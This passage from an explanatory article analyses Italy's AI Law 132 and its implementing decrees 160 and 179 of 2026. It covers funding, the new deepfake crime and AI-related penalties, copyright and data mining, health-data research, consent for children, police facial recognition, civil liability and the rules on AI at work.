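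The law reserves none of the billion for AI, so the whole sum could go to cybersecurity and telecommunications. Basso and Silvia Fregolent of Italia Viva each proposed removing those fields from the article's first paragraph, but the Senate kept them.

The Italian Senate's staff Budget Service examined the financing in June 2024. The Government had told it that the fund's Treasury account held about 1.77 billion euros, enough to cover the investment, and the office had no particular remarks. Its note also shows that a 2018 law created the fund and a 2021 decree authorised the account, both before Meloni took office in October 2022. The billion euros therefore comes from a fund that earlier governments created, which undermines De Priamo's claim that the previous government had put up nothing.

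One billion euros is also a ceiling. Article 23 sets no minimum or deadline, and it does not require the Government to report how much the fund has invested. The law could therefore be fully in force even if the fund had invested far less.

### A law that must cost nothing

Under Article 27, the law must not create new costs for public finances, with one exception. The Foreign Ministry receives 300,000 euros a year in 2025 and 2026 to test AI in its services for citizens and businesses. The Government planned four projects and based the figure on earlier trials, which had cost about 75,000 euros a year each. It took the money from a reserve already set aside for the ministry.

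The Budget Service was more critical of Article 27, which prohibits new costs, than of the billion. It pointed out that such a clause does not guarantee that no costs will arise. Italian accounting law requires the Government to support the clause with data, and the Service asked for evidence that AgID and ACN could do their new work with their existing staff and money. It found that AgID had an unrestricted surplus of 29.5 million euros at the end of 2023, while ACN's budget for that year showed no surplus. ACN has the harder job under the AI Act, because it must inspect systems and penalise breaches.

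The office also cited a warning from the Court of Auditors, which audits Italy's public spending. The court warned that if new duties turn out to need more money, the cost appears later as higher spending on existing services. ACN could instead stay within its budget by carrying out fewer inspections. To prevent this, the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff.

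The opposition focused on investment and skills. In the Senate's final debate, Susanna Camusso of the Democratic Party cited a report by CNEL, a public advisory body on the economy and labour, which found that only 4.7% of Italian firms with more than ten employees invested in AI. It also found that 60.5% of firms with more than 250 employees intended to invest in AI over the next two years, compared with only 16.9% of firms with up to 50. Camusso argued that buying AI would achieve little unless workers also learned basic digital skills.

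The billion does not address this directly, because it finances companies that develop technology, not the small firms that might use it. In March 2025 the Democrats proposed a separate fund to help businesses, especially small ones, put AI research into practice. It would have received 10 million euros in 2025 and 20 million in each of the next two years, but the law does not include it.

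## Crimes, copyright, personal data and the rules left to later decrees

Article 26 of the law makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes and raises the penalties for some existing crimes when the offender uses AI. Most of the law sets out principles or gives tasks to public bodies, but this article applies directly to anyone in Italy. It covers only acts committed since 10 October 2025, because Italian law never applies new crimes retroactively.

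### The deepfake crime

The new Article 612-quater of the criminal code carries one to five years in prison. Its wording did not change between the May 2024 bill and the final law. A prosecutor must prove five things:

- The offender handed over, published or otherwise spread the material. Making a deepfake and keeping it is not a crime under this article.
- The material consists of images, video or voices that someone falsified or altered with AI. Written text does not count.
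- The material could deceive people about whether it is genuine.
- The person harmed did not consent.
- The offender's act caused that person unjust harm.

The offender must also have acted intentionally, which is the general rule for crimes of this kind in Italy. Someone who forwards a fake video believing it is real therefore does not commit this crime.

Suppose Anna clones the voice of her colleague Marco and sends their manager a message in which Marco seems to admit stealing from the company. The manager believes it and suspends him. Anna's conduct meets every element of the offence. One recipient is enough because the article lists handing material over separately from publishing it. Marco must normally file a complaint within three months. Prosecutors can act without a complaint if the deepfake is connected with another crime that doesn't require one, if the victim is incapable because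 of age or infirmity, or if someone targets a public authority because of its functions.

Suppose a fraudster sends Marco's cloned voice to his mother, asks for 3,000 euros and gets it. The article fits this scam less well because its wording suggests that the person harmed is also the person whose consent is missing. Here the mother lost the money, but the voice was Marco's. Ordinary fraud, which carries six months to three years in prison, is a safer charge.

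Article 612-quater also probably does not cover a man who posts a fake nude image of a former partner and openly calls it fake. The post may humiliate her, but the article requires deception, and he deceives nobody about whether the image is genuine. Other crimes, such as defamation, may cover his act.

### Higher penalties for using AI

Article 26 also adds a general aggravating circumstance, which can raise the sentence for almost any crime by up to a third. It applies only when the AI was an insidious means, hindered public or private defence, or made the consequences of the crime worse. A cloned voice would probably count as insidious, so the maximum sentence for the fraud on Marco's mother would rise from three years to four.

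The May 2024 bill had a longer list of special penalties, and the Senate removed most of them.

| Crime committed with AI | May 2024 bill | Law 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Any crime, under the three conditions above | General aggravating circumstance | Unchanged |
| Spreading harmful deepfakes | One to five years | Unchanged |
| Deceiving voters | Ordinary increase, up to a third | Two to six years |
| Rigging the price of unlisted securities | Two to seven years | Unchanged |
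| Impersonating someone | One to three years | No special penalty |
| Fraud, computer fraud and money laundering | Special aggravating circumstances | No special penalty |

The Senate's cuts are reasonable because, under the bill, a money launderer could have faced a heavier sentence for having a chatbot translate an invoice, even if the AI made the crime no more dangerous. The general aggravating circumstance avoids this problem, but the law keeps it for financial crimes. Manipulating the listed markets with AI carries two to seven years in prison and a fine of 25,000 to six million euros, even if the AI didn't make the manipulation harder to detect or more harmful.

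The penalty for deceiving voters applies to an existing crime against political rights, which requires the offender to prevent someone from exercising such a right or make them exercise it against their will. Using a cloned voice to tell voters that their polling station has closed clearly qualifies. It is less clear that the crime covers a fake video that makes voters dislike a candidate, since they still vote as they wish. The crime ordinarily carries one to five years in prison, so an increase of a third would have allowed up to six years and eight months. The Senate instead set a higher minimum but a lower maximum.

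The Senate's Justice Committee asked the committees in charge of the bill to consider splitting off the criminal article and the delegation on unlawful uses of AI and examining them separately, because it wanted one coherent set of rules for every type of crime that people can commit with AI (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto sommario n. 204 del 20/11/2024*, 2024). Alfredo Bazoli of the Democratic Party proposed turning the committee's remarks into formal conditions, but the chair replied that this would put too much political pressure on the other committees over technical points.

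The Senate kept both provisions in the bill, so Italy amended its criminal code for AI in two stages, first by Parliament's law in September 2025 and then by a Government decree a year later.

### Interference in democratic debate

The May 2024 bill prohibited uses of AI that undermine the democratic conduct of political life, and the Senate extended the prohibition to uses that undermine the powers of regional and local institutions. The Chamber then added a broader clause to Article 3(4), which protects the freedom of democratic debate from unlawful interference "by whomever caused", in the interest of national sovereignty and citizens' fundamental rights.

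The clause in Article 3(4) has no penalty and covers only interference that is already unlawful. A foreign government that ran thousands of fake accounts would breach it, but prosecutors would need a separate crime to charge anyone. The clause may matter more inside the Italian state, because it also binds the intelligence services and armed forces in work that Article 6 otherwise exempts from the law.

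### Copyright

Article 25 amends Italy's 1941 copyright law to protect works of "human" intellect. A work made with the help of AI is protected if it results from the author's intellectual work.

Versions of the draft that circulated in April 2024 required the human contribution to be "creative, relevant and demonstrable". The May 2024 bill already had the final wording. Dropping "creative" changed little, because the 1941 law separately requires a work to be creative. Dropping "relevant" and "demonstrable" helps authors more, because they no longer face an explicit threshold for how much they contributed or a suggestion that they must document it. An author who has kept drafts and prompts will still find it easier to prove authorship in a dispute.

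A novelist who asks a chatbot to correct her manuscript keeps her copyright, but someone who types one sentence and accepts the first picture probably has no copyright in it. The article gives no guidance on cases in between, such as an illustrator who generates 200 pictures, combines parts of five and repaints the result, so the courts will have to decide how much work is enough.

The second copyright rule, in Article 25, confirms that Italy's two existing exceptions for text and data mining apply to AI, including generative AI. Text and data mining is the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material, and AI companies use it to train models. Both exceptions are based on an EU directive. One lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research. The other lets anyone else mine works that they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has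 reserved this use.

The May 2024 bill permitted the "reproduction and extraction" of works through AI in line with the two exceptions, but did not mention lawful access or limit the purpose to mining. The Senate added both conditions, which makes it harder to argue that the rule also covers a model's reproduction of a protected work for its users.

Article 26 makes it a crime to mine works in breach of these exceptions, with or without AI. This could apply to a company that copies a newspaper's archive after the publisher has reserved its rights. But the basic penalty under that part of the copyright law is a fine of at most 2,065 euros, so a civil claim for damages is a much greater risk for an AI company.

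### Health data for research

Article 8 makes it easier to use patients' data to develop medical AI. It declares such research a matter of substantial public interest, one of the GDPR's grounds for using health data. The May 2024 bill covered public and non-profit bodies. The Senate added research hospitals known as IRCCS, and private health companies that take part in projects with any of these bodies.

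A public hospital, for example, may train a model on old scans without asking the patients for fresh consent, provided it removes direct identifiers such as names. It must inform the patients, but a general notice on its website is enough. It must then notify the Garante and can start 30 days later unless the Garante blocks the project.

The Senate text also required approval from an ethics committee, but the Chamber deleted this condition, as the Senate's print of bill no. 1146-B shows. Without it, the hospital needs no explicit approval, because the Garante can approve by staying silent. The deletion also narrowed the review, since an ethics committee can ask whether a project is worth doing and fair to patients, while the Garante checks whether it complies with data protection law.

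Article 9, which the Senate added, leaves further simplification to the health minister. The minister had 120 days, until 7 February 2026, to consult the Garante and issue a decree on the use of personal data for research with AI.

### Children under 14

Under Article 4(4), children under 14 need a parent's consent to access AI technologies. The Chamber clarified that a parent must also consent to the processing of the child's data. Minors aged 14 to 17 can consent to the use of their own data if the information they receive is easy to find and understand.

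The rule is so broad that, read literally, it requires a 12-year-old to get permission to use a translation app. It is also hard to enforce, because the article sets no penalty, does not specify who must obtain the consent and does not require companies to check a user's age. Parliament did not adopt the Justice Committee's suggestion to distinguish between AI systems by the AI Act's risk categories, which would have allowed stricter rules for a companion chatbot than for a spelling checker.

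### What the Garante asked for

On 2 August 2024 the Garante gave a favourable opinion on the bill, subject to ten groups of conditions (Opinion no. 477, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge*, 2024). It also warned that the bill's many general principles might overlap with the AI Act. The opinion was not binding, and Parliament did not follow most of it.

| The Garante's request | Result in Law 132 |
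|---|---|
| One general article requiring all AI processing of personal data to comply with data protection law | Not adopted |
| Age checks for children, and a reference to the data protection code instead of the age of 14 | No age checks; the age stays, beside a reference to the code |
| No general website notices for the reuse of health data | Website notices remain |
| The GDPR's safeguards for research, written into Article 8 | Not adopted |
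| Work rules that also cover recruitment | Not adopted |
| A seat on the committee that coordinates AgID and ACN | Not adopted |
| A rule on who authorises live facial recognition by the police | Left to a later decree |

Article 11 protects workers within an employment relationship, but employers also use AI to sort job applications. The Garante proposed closing this gap with one sentence extending the article's protections to the period before hiring.

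Parliament did give the Garante two roles that were not among the authority's conditions, advising on the health minister's decree and on guidelines for anonymising health data.

### What Parliament left to the Government

Articles 16 and 24 delegate much of the remaining detail to the Government, which had 12 months, until 10 October 2026, with short extensions in some circumstances. The delegation in the May 2024 bill covered the choice of authorities, education and research, and unlawful uses of AI. The Senate added the powers of the authorities, police use, civil liability and the whole of Article 16.

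| Subject | Clause | Decree |
|---|---|---|
| Police use of AI | Article 24(2)(h) | 160/2026 |
| Crimes, civil liability and AI in criminal investigations | Article 24(3) and (5) | 160/2026 |
| Powers of the authorities, and penalties under the AI Act | Article 24(2)(a) to (d), (m) and (n) | 179/2026 |
| Training, schools, universities and research | Article 24(2)(e) to (g), (i) and (l) | 179/2026 |
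| Data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training AI | Article 16 | A chapter in the draft of 179/2026 |

Article 16 authorises rules on the rights and duties of anyone who uses data or algorithms to train AI, with damages, injunctions and penalties for breaches. The Chamber's limit on duties beyond the AI Act prevents a decree from setting, for example, a stricter Italian standard for the quality of data used to train high-risk systems, which the Act already regulates. A decree could still regulate matters outside the Act, such as who may use a company's confidential dataset.

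The Government seems to have chosen that route. Its draft had a chapter on "business information and technical-industrial experience" concerning data, algorithms and mathematical methods. The quoted phrase is almost exactly how Italy's industrial property code describes trade secrets.

The cabinet gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees on 10 June 2026. Alfredo Mantovano, an under-secretary in the Prime Minister's Office, said they made Italy the first country with comprehensive national legislation on AI, according to *AI*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Italy has a good claim to be first in the EU, but South Korea's general AI law had taken effect that January.

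### Decree 160: police and liability

The Government sent the draft on police use and liability to Parliament on 24 June (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). The cabinet gave it final approval on 4 August. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 took effect on 30 September, ten days before the deadline.

The decree lets the police identify people in real time from their faces or other biometric data if the judicial authorities authorise it. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a legal news article, explains that they may do so to identify or locate people suspected of certain serious crimes, and to find fugitives. The AI Act allows a state to let either a court or an independent administrative authority give the authorisation. The Garante had asked for that role in 2024, but the Government chose the courts.

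The most controversial rule allows organisers' ticket data to be linked to images of people's faces at places and events with particular security needs, and lets the police use facial recognition if a crime takes place. The system deletes the data automatically after seven days.

In Domani's article *L'Ia all'italiana*, criminal lawyers objected that this is "preventive biometric identification" of an undifferentiated crowd, no longer a targeted search for a suspect. Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi had defended the draft in June, saying that AI supports police work and never replaces human decisions, as Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA. Piantedosi* (2026) reported. His answer does not address the lawyers' objection to collecting data on people whom nobody suspects. The stronger defence is that the police may run the recognition only after a crime and within seven days, though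 everyone who attends still gives up some anonymity in advance.

The decree adds Article 437-bis to the criminal code. Article 26 of the law punishes people who misuse AI, and the new article also covers those responsible for keeping it safe. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) sets out the penalties. Failing to adopt the required safety or human-oversight measures for a high-risk system carries one to five years in prison if it endangers life or safety, and two to eight if it endangers national security. Unlawfully altering such a system carries two to six years, or three to ten if it endangers national security. Companies can also face penalties for the new crime.

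The May 2024 bill would have let the Government punish missing safety measures even if their absence endangered nobody. In the final delegation, Parliament required a concrete danger to life, safety or national security.

The crime of omission may have little effect at first because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems to 2027 (Fabi, 2026, *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*). Until then, a hospital accused of running a high-risk triage system without human oversight could argue that the law did not yet require the missing measures. The crime of altering a system does not depend on those duties in the same way.

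The decree's civil liability rules make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. A claimant can ask the judge to order access to technical documents, including those on risk management and human oversight. If the defendant refuses, the judge can take the refusal into account as evidence. If the defendant has breached a relevant duty, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm. Claimants can also sue in a court near their home and claim directly from the defendant's insurer.

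These rules help anyone injured by a faulty AI system, since they rarely have the information to show how it failed. The European Commission proposed similar help for claimants in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the Italian decree fills a gap left by the EU.

### Decree 179: supervision, training and work

The Government nearly missed the deadline for the second decree. The Unified Conference, where the state meets the regions and local authorities, considered the draft at a special session on 20 July, according to Conferenza Unificata's *Repertorio atti n. 88/CU del 20 luglio 2026* (2026). The Garante gave its opinion on 29 July (Garante Privacy, 2026). The Government adopted Legislative Decree 179 on 7 October and published it the next day. The decree took effect after the deadline, on 23 October according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, but the deadline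 applied to its adoption.

The decree was mainly meant to give the authorities the powers to enforce the AI Act. Parliament had instructed the Government to let ACN demand information from providers, inspect them without notice and check real-world tests of high-risk systems. AgID and ACN also needed the power to impose the Act's fines, which can reach 7% of a company's turnover.

The cabinet gave training a prominent place in the draft. The Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026) calls training the condition that makes the national AI strategy possible. Parliament had asked for AI courses for professionals, more science and technology in schools, and university teaching on how to use AI and interpret its results. Article 24 prohibits new costs, so schools and universities must find the staff and time within their existing budgets.

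The draft also had provisions on work, an area where the law had added almost nothing. NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* described the new rules in November 2026. Employers must inform workers about AI systems that affect decisions. An employee can ask how much the AI influenced a decision, and a sanction based on unlawful use of AI is void. These rules partly address the complaints of CGIL and the Five Star Movement about the 2025 law, but they do not ban dismissals by algorithm.

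The legal basis for these rules is open to challenge because none of the criteria in Article 24 mentions employment, and a decree that exceeds its delegation is invalid under the Italian Constitution. An employer could raise this point if a court declares its sanction void. The Government's best answer is Article 24(2)(b), which allows any change to existing law that is necessary to comply fully with the AI Act. The Government would have to show that the new protections were necessary because of the Act, which classes many AI systems used to manage workers as high-risk.
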